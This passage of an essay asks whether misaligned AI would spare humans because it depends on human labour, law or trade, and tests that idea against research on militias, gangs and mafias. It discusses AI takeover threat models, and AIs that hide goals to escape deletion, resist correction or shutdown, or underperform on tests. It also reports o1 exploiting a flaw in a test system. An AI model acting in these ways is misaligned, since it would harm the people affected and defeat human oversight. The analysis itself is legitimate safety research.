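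The conclusion also depends on the AI wanting something that people produce. Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI and expects it to have little reason to steal, though it might still do enormous damage as a side effect of its other activities. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the damage, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But payment works only if people have something the AI wants, and a self-sufficient AI may want nothing they could offer.

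### A stake in the law

An AI that no longer wanted what humans produce might still want a legal system. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether robots and people share a law. Most of his students wanted weak robots that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop he attended were happy to have powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the importance of shared law.

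Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for somewhere they could earn a living, buy things they liked and go about without much fear of robbery. They probably wouldn't consult a survey of national values, and they wouldn't pick a country whose people were sickly and stupid. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, he wanted them to be as capable as possible, provided they kept the law, because they would then make better trading partners.

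For a later period, when people have few skills to sell, Hanson compared the choice to picking a country to retire in. A pensioner needs the locals to respect her savings, even if they don't want her labour. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their property in a world they no longer ran. A 2010 follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, compares people to horses, most of which could no longer earn their keep once cars arrived. Unlike horses, people have savings, and Hanson thought that even modest savings could support many descendants if their property rights were secure.

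This stake differs from the one in Thompson's model, and it could outlast an AI's need for human workers. The idea seems to be that AIs would depend on property and contract law to deal with each other, so robbing people would damage a system that also protected their own property.

How much protection this gives depends on how much damage the robbery would do. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts by observing that a powerful AI would seem to gain by taking someone's property whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner would produce with it. Suppose a pensioner owns land worth 500 to an AI, seizing it would cost 50, and she produces nothing. The AI would gain 450, so the law protects her only if the AI would lose at least that much by breaking it, through punishment or because other AIs became less willing to deal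 with it. The reply describes a change of mind, from expecting law to protect people only until AI became much more powerful than they were to thinking somewhat better of Hanson's idea.

AIs might be able to rob humans without making their own property less secure, by agreeing that the law no longer covered humans. Legal systems have made exceptions like this before. Courts in the slave states of America enforced contracts between slave owners while denying slaves any property at all, and the owners' property was not obviously less secure as a result. Hanson's follow-up contains a partial answer. He recommended that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible, which would make it harder to exclude humans from the law. If land registers didn't record which owners were human, for example, it would be harder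 to rob humans without alarming everyone else.

### Contracts between people and AIs

Hanson's robots already live under a shared law. In 2024 a law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked how people and misaligned AIs might get there from a position in which each has reason to attack first. People want to switch the AI off or retrain it, because it uses up resources for a purpose they don't share. The AI can't achieve its goal if they succeed, so it has reason to disable them before they try. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone:

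| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. They do better by attacking either way, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard example of sensible choices by each side leaving both worse off. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume, among other things, that attacking is better than having to defend, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation.

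They argue that threats of punishment won't help, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people would have strong reasons to violate it and the AI would know that. The two sides also couldn't rely on a court to enforce a peace treaty, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to bring a case.

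Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People could then offer an AI computing power in exchange for, say, a cure for a disease. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides a little richer. The prospect of many more deals would give both a reason not to attack.

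To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that trade brings each side 500 a year for as long as both remain peaceful, and that both have a discount factor of 0.9. The trade is then worth 5,000 to each of them today, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 8,000, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5,000. A side that expects peace now does better by staying peaceful, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. In this example, rights would not be enough if both sides were less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the trade would be worth only 1,000 to each side, peace would be worth 4,000, and both would attack as before.

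Rights would also give an AI something to lose. An AI with a bank account and a profitable business can pay fines, and the threat of a fine might deter it. Salib and Goldstein therefore think AI rights would make AI easier to regulate. They also expect comparative advantage to keep people useful as trading partners for longer than most commentators think.

Salib and Goldstein's argument leaves out the most powerful AIs. They divide AI systems into three classes by power. People can reliably control the weakest, and they put GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, in this class because its developer could switch it off instantly. The strongest could easily destroy humanity, might need nothing from it and would run no risk by attacking. Their proposal is for the systems in between, which have roughly human abilities and can't be sure of winning a fight. They expect such systems to predominate in the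 short and medium term, and they argue that even a superintelligence wouldn't belong to the strongest class if it still gained from trade. But they give law a role only where the AI has something to fear or gain from people. Thompson's last three cases concern AIs that no longer fear punishment, so his argument has to rest on gain alone.

### Whether AIs would keep to the rules

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), a post on an online forum, makes a similar proposal. Barnett expects misaligned AIs to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Developers could modify or delete them at any time, so the AIs would have good reason to hide their real goals and try to escape. He fears an arms race in which people watch AIs more and more closely and AIs get better at deceiving them. If an AI could own itself, earn money and pursue its goals openly, it would have less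 reason to hide. Barnett would combine these freedoms with controls on AI. His post drew an objection that applies to most of this view.

One commenter on Barnett's post brought up drug cartels, which may turn to violence partly because no court will protect their property. A rogue AI that people would shut down if they found it may be in a similar position. Legal status would let it settle disputes as a legitimate business does, and would give it a stake in a system it otherwise has strong reason to evade.

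Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that by the same reasoning, we could stop burglars from sneaking about at night by handing them our money. An AI that is allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but an AI that can also start a pandemic without being caught might make even more. Byrnes argued that whatever the law allows, a capable AI without friendly motives will look for profitable ways to break it.

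In his example, an AI could double its wealth if certain humans fell ill and died, but it would have a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with an average of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its present wealth. An AI that cared only about its average wealth would go ahead. To deter it, people would have to catch it at least half the time or find a penalty worse than losing everything.

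Barnett thought that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted to make paperclips would usually lose more than it gained from crime, since people could imprison or deactivate it and it would then make none. Byrnes answered that people underestimate how often crime might benefit them, because they hardly ever look into it. Most people don't weigh the pros and cons of murdering a colleague, because the idea doesn't occur to them. Byrnes attributed this to people's innate wish to fit in and to look good to those they respect, and he saw no reason to expect the same wish in a powerful AI.

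Barnett replied that human cooperation rests mainly on social structures. Societies have learned to punish antisocial schemes, so the schemes usually fail and people avoid them. When cheating works, it spreads. His example was students using ChatGPT to write their essays, which became common despite widespread disapproval. He said people adopted contract law and banks because they were useful, and only later came to feel that honouring a contract was right. He expected rational AIs facing similar problems to develop similar motives.

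The example of the students shows that the wish to fit in doesn't stop people from cheating once it is easy and profitable. It is weaker evidence that punishment alone could stop them, because somebody has to do the punishing. Byrnes made this point in his next reply, where he suggested that about 1% of people don't care about social norms for their own sake, and that the other 99% will shame and punish them even when doing so leaves the punishers somewhat worse off. If the proportions were reversed, society would have to worry about whether each police officer, judge and tax inspector would take a bribe, and about whether the people supervising them could be trusted.

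This reply matters more in some periods than in others. When the first AIs receive legal rights, most police officers and judges will presumably still be human, and whatever sense of duty they have can support Barnett's incentives. That support will shrink as AIs take over enforcement, unless the AIs have acquired something like a sense of duty.

Barnett also argued that in that later period, as people became less important, AIs could harm them more easily but would have less reason to, because people would seldom be in their way. He compared people then to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never threaten anyone else's plans. AIs might also adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, since each could expect to be weaker than its successors one day. Byrnes replied that AIs with no attachment to norms would follow this one only if somebody enforced it. The comparison with hunter-gatherers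 is not very comforting either, because many of them lost their land to farmers and ranchers who had little to fear from them but wanted the land.

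## The view that AI would lack the stake or outgrow it

Many writers on AI risk accept Olson's argument that a settled bandit spares his victims because he lives off their work. They conclude that an AI whose machines could do that work would not have this reason to spare people, and that it might have a better use for their land.

### A gap in the sunlight

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes a popular reason for optimism. The optimistic view is that an AI that wanted energy or metal would leave Earth alone because it could find far more of both in space. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with collectors to catch all its light. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that light, so the AI would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a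 gap for Earth. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury goods group, is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who asks. Similarly, the AI would need some reason to leave the gap, however little energy it gave up.

The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the light, rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect this. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a hacking test that OpenAI gave its model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 exploited a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard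 problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence about how much an AI would want, because the task had a definite end.

### Factories and states that run without people

Whether a rogue AI could do without people depends on how much others have automated as well as on its own abilities, because it could take over existing infrastructure instead of building an economy from nothing. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) lists things that could help a misaligned AI gain power, including money, computing power and human workers. The AI would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten the workers. It could much more easily take over factories, vehicles and power grids that run without workers, and Carlsmith thinks there may be many more of these by the time AI is capable enough to try. Companies will have built them for ordinary commercial reasons.

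Carlsmith allows that the AI might fail. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, and some research needs slow physical experiments. People might also contain a series of worsening failures and tighten the rules after each one. In 2021 he put the chance that misaligned AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

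States might also stop needing their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments treat citizens tolerably in part because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

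The evidence for this view includes *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else. If AI profits came to supply most tax revenue, and machines did most of the policing, other governments could be in a similar position. But the comparison supports only a limited conclusion. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say but spend a lot of oil money on them, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

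A rogue AI's stake might cover only part of the host society. So far it has been hard to do great harm to the population without also harming the economy and the state, partly because the economy depends on people's work. In the United States about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If automated firms produced the chips and electricity, an AI could depend completely on that economy and want to protect its power stations, yet lose almost nothing if the people living nearby starved.

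### What people could get by bargaining

Mohseni's preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns these worries into a model. Biologists call a relationship a *mutualism* if both partners do better than they would without each other. Mohseni asks when people and AI could have one, and compares how well off people are with AI to how well off they were before it. This benchmark is demanding because people could fall well below it and still survive, as the peasants under Olson's bandit do.

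The model treats all AI systems as one party and all people as another, and the two divide a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy. If people get a large enough share to keep working, the AI can make full use of its own share. Without their work, it produces only a fraction θ, called its *independence*, of what the same resources would otherwise yield. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

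Take an AI that cares nothing for people. If it leaves them a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces 1 − *x* of its full output. If it takes everything and does without them, it produces θ. It gains from cooperating only if

1 − *x* > θ,

so it will never leave people more than 1 − θ. An AI with an independence of 0.6 would give up at most 40% of the resources.

A 40% share could be enough for people to live as well as before, because AI would presumably make resources more productive in their hands too. If it made resources five times as productive, they would need only a fifth. Exchange could then keep people above their pre-AI level only while θ is below 0.8. At 0.85, the AI would give up at most 15%, so no deal would suit both sides. This assumes that a fifth is also enough to keep people working. If the AI had to leave them 30% to get any useful work out of them, the limit would fall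 to 0.7.

The AI's raw capability doesn't appear in this condition. An AI ten times as capable produces ten times as much with people's help and ten times as much without it, so the comparison doesn't change. Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove, that more capable AIs will also be more independent. If people kept finding new work that machines couldn't do, θ might never come close to 1.

Even below the limit, a deal that is good for people is possible but not guaranteed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and a powerful AI could make failure very bad for people. Suppose a breakdown would leave people half as well off as they were before AI, and a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep them working. By Mohseni's formulas, an AI with all the bargaining power would leave them about 8% of the resources, making them half as well off as before,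 even if the AI can produce nothing without them. In Mohseni's illustration, people need a third of the resources, so an acceptable deal exists until θ reaches two thirds. But the AI's bargaining power grows with θ, and people fall below their old level when θ is only about 0.34.

If several AIs want to work with the same people, they bid up the people's share, though never beyond 1 − θ. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until none of them gets more than it would have had without a deal. A group does better only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one example, 5% of the population controls such a bottleneck and stays above its old level until θ passes 0.92, even though the AI cares about nobody. When θ is only 0.5, the other 95% stay above theirs only if the AI cares about them a good deal, because Mohseni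 assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Most people could therefore lose their leverage even if humanity as a whole kept it.

People could also threaten to do damage. In the model, a fully independent AI will leave people a share no larger than the fraction of its output that they could destroy. If they could destroy 30 of its 100 units of output, it would give up as much as 30% of the resources to avoid a fight, more than the fifth they need. Once its output had grown to 1,000 units, the same threat would get them at most 3%. Punishment, which restrains the AI in Thompson's simplest case, therefore stops working unless people's ability to do damage grows with the AI's output.

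Mohseni also looks at very unequal partnerships in nature. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, have survived for as long as their hosts have needed them. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do the work it needed from its mitochondrion, then lost the mitochondrion. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

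### When the AI can work the mines itself

Thompson's model includes time, which Mohseni's basic model leaves out. A small change to the earlier zinc example shows how independence affects a patient AI, though the figures and the inference are not Thompson's.

In that example the AI could tax people 30 tonnes a year, or seize 100 tonnes at once and find only 5 tonnes a year afterwards. A discount factor of about 0.74 was enough to restrain it. Now suppose it has machines that could work the same mines after it had driven people off, and that they would bring in 40 tonnes a year after costs. The condition for restraint was

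δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

which becomes 60δ ≥ 70 when the first-year haul *S* is 100, the later yearly takings *s* are 40 and the yearly tax *T* is 30. So δ would have to be at least 1.17. A discount factor can't be greater than 1, so no degree of patience restrains this AI.

By stealing instead of taxing, the AI gets 100 tonnes rather than 30 in the first year and 40 rather than 30 in every later year, so even a patient AI has no future loss to deter it. Patience makes stealing more attractive. At a discount factor of 0.5, stealing is worth 140 tonnes today and taxing 60, a difference of 80. At 0.9, stealing is worth 460 and taxing 300, a difference of 160.

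The AI can reach this point while people are still much better miners than its machines. If people dig 100 tonnes a year, the machines dig less than half as much, but the AI keeps everything the machines dig and only 30 tonnes of what people dig. Offering to pay a higher tax wouldn't help people if the AI taxes as Olson's bandit does, because it has already chosen the rate that brings in the most, and people would dig less at a higher rate.

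The machines matter because they use the same mines. If they worked a deposit that nobody else wanted, they would bring in 40 tonnes whether or not the AI robbed anyone. That extra income, like the income from the bandit's silver mine, would not affect how the AI treated people.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage left, they stay as well off as before only if the AI wants them to be. Mohseni represents the AI's concern for people as a number *a* between 0 and 1, which is the weight it gives to their well-being. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − *a*, to its own goal.

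Consider a fully independent AI deciding whether to leave people the share *x* that they need. It gives up κ*x* of its own output, where κ is its capability, or what it could produce with all the resources. People get a well-being of 0.632, the model's figure for their level before AI. Leaving them the share is worthwhile to the AI only if

0.632*a* ≥ (1 − *a*)κ*x*,

which rearranges to

*a* ≥ κ*x* / (κ*x* + 0.632).

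If people need a fifth of the resources, the lowest alignment that could be enough rises quickly with capability:

| Capability κ | Minimum alignment *a* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

A more capable AI has to care more about people to leave them land, because each acre would do more for its own goal. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on the model's units for the AI's output and people's well-being. The upward trend holds whatever the units, but it requires an *insatiable goal*, one that more resources always serve. An AI that wanted a thousand paperclips would soon have no use for another acre, however capable it became. The trend also requires extra resources to become more valuable to the AI, relative to their value to people, as its capability grows.

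Mohseni tested how much this assumption matters by trying more than 16,000 combinations of the model's parameters. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the case for near-perfect alignment depends almost entirely on what the AI wants.

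### Stopping in time

People who saw this coming could refuse to build more independent AI while they still had leverage. Mohseni's model suggests that going further might make both sides richer if the AI promised people a fair share later. But the AI could break that promise once it was stronger, so people may do better to stop and forgo the gains. An AI that cares moderately about people can make these wasteful stops more common, because people are already doing well and have more to lose by going on. In one example, people stop wastefully in 65% of cases when the AI cares nothing for them, in 86% when its alignment is 0.8, and never when it is 0.998 or more.

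People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they will halt any AI that looks too capable, a capable AI that values being allowed to continue has reason to do badly on their tests, even if it cares about people. A reassuring result might then come from a weak AI or from a capable one hiding its ability.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson answers that people would remain useful even to an AI that did everything better. Noah Smith (2024) makes the same point about jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that because the amount of AI is limited, people could still find well-paid work on tasks that AI was too valuable to be used for.

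*on comparative advantage and agi*, a forum post, objects that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and an AI could do it with $5 worth of computing. No employer who could use the AI would pay the person more than 50 cents an hour, which in most cities wouldn't cover food and rent. If computing were so scarce that the AI cost $500 for the same job, the person could earn up to $50 an hour, and Smith's optimism depends on that kind of scarcity.

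He allows for an exception: AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to him, quotes his answer that most governments would probably limit AI's energy use or tax its owners. That seems likely where governments still answer to their citizens. But people would then depend on politics for protection rather than on comparative advantage, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would have less reason to protect people they no longer needed.

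The principle also leaves out the possibility of seizing a trading partner's property, as a textbook example in Yudkowsky's essay shows. Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns by itself, but only 25 if it makes extra buns and trades them for hot dogs from Sylvania, which is slower at making both. The trade also saves Sylvania five hours. But if Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's kitchens, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who could have gained from peaceful trade but could gain more by taking the land.

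In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage only shows that θ is less than 1. People stay as well off as before only if 1 − θ is larger than the share of resources they require. If their help adds 5% to what the AI can produce but keeping them takes 20% of its resources, their help doesn't make up for what they use.

The forum discussion *comparative advantage and ai* includes the more hopeful idea that coordination is usually a bigger obstacle to trade than a difference in power. Humans can't make a deal with mosquitoes, but an AI might be able to make one with us. The discussion also includes the objection that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if mosquitoes could trade.

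### People who cost almost nothing

Growth might shrink the share of resources people need until an AI would hardly miss it. If they needed only 1%, exchange could work until θ reached 0.99. People would also need less goodwill from the AI. Suppose they need a fifth of the resources when κ is 10 and a fiftieth when κ is 100. The AI gives up the same amount of output in both cases, so the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. It would rise to 0.97 if people still needed a fifth.

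Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an AI with an insatiable goal can use whatever it gets. This is a good reason to doubt that people's needs will shrink forever, but those needs may already be tiny compared with what a spacefaring AI could reach. If all of the Sun's light is to be divided and people need one part in 2.2 billion of it, an AI with a κ of 1,000 would need an alignment of less than one in a million.

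Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system would hardly matter if developers could make an AI care about people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, and that is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He is right about an AI that cares a lot, but developers who instilled only a trace of concern would have much more reason for hope if sparing people took almost none of the AI's resources. An AI with no concern at all would still close any gap in its solar collectors that let sunlight reach Earth.

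### An AI that needs nothing from people

An AI that didn't need people might have no reason to bother them. Barnett thinks suitable laws could leave the vast majority of misaligned AIs with no practical reason to harm anyone. He expects the exceptions, AIs that wanted something like theft for its own sake, to be rare.

Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking any of it. But an AI that needed nothing from people could still want their land, and it could get the land by outbidding them rather than attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how land, energy and raw materials could become unaffordable for people even while the economy produced more than ever.

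Steven Byrnes, in his exchange with Barnett, described a more violent possibility, in which AIs that didn't care about people could all gain by agreeing to wipe them out and divide up their property. A pandemic wouldn't make the AIs ill, and the recession it caused would matter to them only while people still did useful work.

People may also want to be able to correct an AI or switch it off, which gives it a reason to resist them even if its goal is modest. In another of Mohseni's results, an AI accepts correction only if it cares enough about people. It has to care more when correction is more likely to work, because it then has more to lose.

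### Paying it to stop

Thompson suggested that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it did as a side effect. Yudkowsky compares paying an AI for sunlight to getting $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might value the Oreo at more than $77, but he can buy one for much less in a shop. People would have to offer the AI something it couldn't make, buy or take more cheaply.

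People could pay an AI to stop harming them, most obviously with their property. Suppose polluting a river saves an AI 50, and people own land worth 500 to it. If they offered it land worth 60 to stop, it would gain 10 by accepting. But if it could seize all the land at a cost of 100, it would gain 400 and could keep polluting. Payment therefore helps only if something else already protects people's property.

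Paying could also invite further demands. Byrnes pointed out that if people paid an AI not to release a pandemic, the same AI or a different one could make the same threat five minutes later and ask for far more.

If people can't protect their own property, the law has to do it, as Hanson hoped it would. Mohseni objects that the law needs an enforcer. Once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer has to be either another AI, which must itself care about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

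## Whether their stake is what restrains criminals

Thompson and his critics disagree about whether AI will keep a stake in human society, but most of them accept that a large stake restrains whoever has one. Olson believed this about bandits, based on theory and some history. Economists have since collected much better evidence from militias, gangs and mafias, and it only partly supports him.

Besides a stake, fear of the state, human ties or lack of means may hold a criminal back. These explanations differ about when harm should fall:

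| What restrains the criminal | Harm should fall when he |
|---|---|
| Stake | bears more of the damage, or expects to stay longer |
| Fear of the state | is likelier to face punishment, or has more to lose by it |
| Human ties | cares more about his victims, or about what others think of him |
| Lack of means | loses weapons, helpers or access to targets |

To distinguish the effect of a stake from the effect of fear of punishment, a researcher would keep policing constant and vary how much of the damage the criminals bear. For example, two harbours might have identical police forces, but a single gang collects from every ship in one while ten gangs compete for the ships in the other. If a stake restrains gangs, the single gang should do less damage to trade. The test would work best on damage that the police ignore because, as Schelling pointed out, a large organisation also suffers more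 from any crackdown it provokes. Nobody seems to have run this test cleanly, but a military operation in central Africa came fairly close.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of much of the country's east in the 1990s, and militias, foreign rebels and renegade army units began taxing the villages and mines there. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two sudden price rises to study when such groups become stationary bandits. His surveyors spent about a week in each of 239 villages, working with elders and miners to reconstruct the history of the village and nearby mines since 1995.

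Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs roughly 20 kilograms a day and porters carry it out in sacks, so an armed group at the mine can see it and tax it. A day's gold weighs one to ten grams, so a miner can hide it by swallowing it.

When Sony announced the PlayStation 2 in 2000, processing firms rushed to buy coltan, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups set up at the coltan mines, taxed the ore on its way out and protected the miners. After 2006 the price of gold rose sharply, and this time the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. There they sold permits to work in the mines and introduced poll taxes and taxes on market stalls.

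The groups settled where they could take a regular share, and they protected what they taxed, much as Olson would have expected. But they fought over the mines first, and in 2000 the share of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points. A price rise is also a poor test of restraint, because it attracts rivals as well as giving the group holding a mine more to protect.

People didn't always gain from having a settled bandit, either. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Villages did better under militias or army units than with no bandit, but they did no better under armed groups from outside, even though those groups provided security at mines about as often as the regional militias did. He suggests that militias and soldiers gave more weight to the population's interests. That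 may be right, but affection can't be the whole explanation, because regional militias accounted for most of the militias' good results and villagers regarded them as legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 17% for outsiders.

One of the outside groups was the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel force that controlled most of Basile, a remote chiefdom, from 2005. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that the FDLR ran courts there and took about $65 a year in taxes from each household. Its villages suffered armed attacks about half as often as villages elsewhere.

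In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent roughly 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The FDLR withdrew from Basile into the hilly forest nearby. It could no longer tax the villages, but it could still rob them because the army was spread too thinly to keep it out. Before the operation, the FDLR's villages had about a 7% chance of an FDLR attack in any year. Henn and colleagues compared them with other villages and estimated that the operation raised that chance by 24 percentage points. Pillaging accounted for about 90% of the increase, which lasted four or five years. One villager said that armed groups that don't hold a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

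Most of the other explanations don't fit the FDLR's behavior. Fear of soldiers doesn't explain its earlier restraint, because it held back when there were hardly any soldiers around and attacked more after thousands had arrived. Fear did affect how it attacked, as it avoided villages where soldiers were present and often came at night. The fighters had been just as capable of pillaging before 2009. Ties to the villagers didn't stop them either, since some victims had lived beside their attackers for years and knew them by name.

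Need is harder to rule out as an explanation. The fighters had lost their income, and hunger may have led them to rob people they would otherwise have left alone. But the FDLR had pillaged villages it did not control even before the operation, while it was still collecting taxes in Basile. This comparison comes close to the ideal test, because the same group held back where it could tax and plundered where it couldn't, though the villages also differed in other ways, such as how remote they were.

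The FDLR's stake was not especially large. Henn and colleagues put its taxes at perhaps 7% to 11% of what people earned, so it lost about ten cents for every dollar their income fell. An average pillage took about $20 worth of goods per household. The FDLR would therefore lose by pillaging a village it taxed if the raid eventually cost each household more than about $200 in earnings. A raid in which armed men abduct neighbours and drive families into the forest could easily do that.

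This stake protected villagers from violence more than from loss of money. After the operation, taxes in an average village fell by about $7,300 a year, and state officials now collected what remained. The operation added about 22 pillages a year for every hundred villages. The average pillage took about $5,500, so the added loss was roughly $1,200 a year per village. On these figures, people kept more of their money. But in any given year a village became 24 percentage points more likely to suffer a kidnapping and 18 points more likely to suffer a rape.

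### Gangs that stopped fighting

In 2015 El Salvador had the world's highest murder rate, at 103 per 100,000 people, largely because two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, were fighting over territory where they could extort businesses. In March 2016 their leaders agreed to respect each other's boundaries. Within three months the murder rate had fallen by nearly half.

In *Market Structure and Extortion*, Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024) studied how the pact affected extortion. A large wholesaler gave them records of more than 50,000 payments its delivery drivers had made to gangs, averaging about $8 each. The researchers compared districts where both gangs had been active with districts that one gang already dominated, where the pact should have made little difference.

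After the pact, the gangs took 20% to 25% more, although a gang with secure territory has more reason to think about next year and might be expected to take less. Brown and colleagues argue that before the pact, gangs took less than the most profitable amount because they didn't have enough members to both fight rivals and collect more money. Arrests of gang members for making threats also rose after the pact, which fits this explanation.

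The pact reduced one kind of harm and increased another. Murders fell mainly where the gangs had been fighting each other, but changed little where one gang already ruled. That looks like a ceasefire between rivals rather than new concern for the local economy. The wholesaler passed the cost on, and pharmacies in the affected areas charged 8% more for medicines. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses that people control with medicine rose 9%.

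There is some sign that the gangs' stake restrained how they treated the drivers. Both before and after the pact, they were willing to use violence or seize goods, but generally preferred a steady payment to anything that would stop the lorries coming back. Fear of the state may have contributed to the pact itself, because the government was debating tougher measures when the gangs made it.

The state later had a much larger effect. After gangs killed more than 80 people over a weekend in March 2022, the government declared a state of emergency and then arrested over 80,000 people. By 2024 the official murder rate was about 2 per 100,000. Human rights groups have documented many arbitrary arrests, and few researchers trust every official figure, but nobody disputes that the gangs lost most of their power. They had as much reason as before to keep lorries running and shops open, but now most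 of their members were in prison and the rest had good reason to fear arrest.

### What a settled mafia costs

Olson thought that a mafia with a secure monopoly would want business in its territory to do well. Italian mafias have held territory for more than a century, so they are a natural test case for his claim.

The mafias' home regions are poor, but poverty may have helped to create the mafias. *The Economic Costs of Organized Crime* (Pinotti, 2012) therefore looks at Apulia and Basilicata, two southern regions that had little organised crime until the 1970s. It arrived for reasons that had little to do with their economies. Cigarette smugglers moved their routes to the Adriatic coast, the authorities sent convicted mafiosi to live in the two regions, and an earthquake in 1980 brought in a great deal of relief money that criminals could steal.

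To estimate how the two regions would have done without mafias, Pinotti built a comparison from other Italian regions, weighted to match the real regions' early development. It was about 62% Abruzzo and 38% Molise, two nearby southern regions. Output per person grew almost identically in the comparison and the real regions until the early 1970s. Over the next thirty years the real regions fell 16% behind, while their murder rate rose to about 3 per 100,000 above the comparison's. Electricity use fell behind even further, so the missing output had not simply moved into the black market.

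With only two affected regions, it is hard to exclude other causes. Sardinia, which had no strong mafia, also fell well behind its own comparison. Later researchers who reran the calculation with different software found a slightly smaller loss. Still, private investment fell only after the violence had started, which is some evidence that crime caused the decline rather than the other way round.

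The 16% loss is consistent with Olson's claim that settled bandits do less harm than roving ones, because Pinotti compared mafias with no mafias. But the loss shows that a mafia's stake in a society may do little to protect that society. By the rule Olson applied to lobbies, a mafia that collects 3% of a region's income has no reason to avoid damage that costs the region less than about 33 times what the mafia gains, so it could make the region much poorer without acting against its own interests.

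Mafias also get part of their income from outside the places they prey on. Giovanni Falcone, a judge who helped to convict hundreds of Sicilian mafiosi, estimated that public investment supplied more than a fifth of the Mafia's profits. Much of that money comes from taxpayers in the rest of Italy. If it keeps arriving however badly the local economy does, local damage doesn't reduce that part of the Mafia's income. Pinotti found that public investment gradually replaced private investment in Apulia and Basilicata, which would have made the mafias' stake there even smaller.

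#### The bombings of 1992 and 1993

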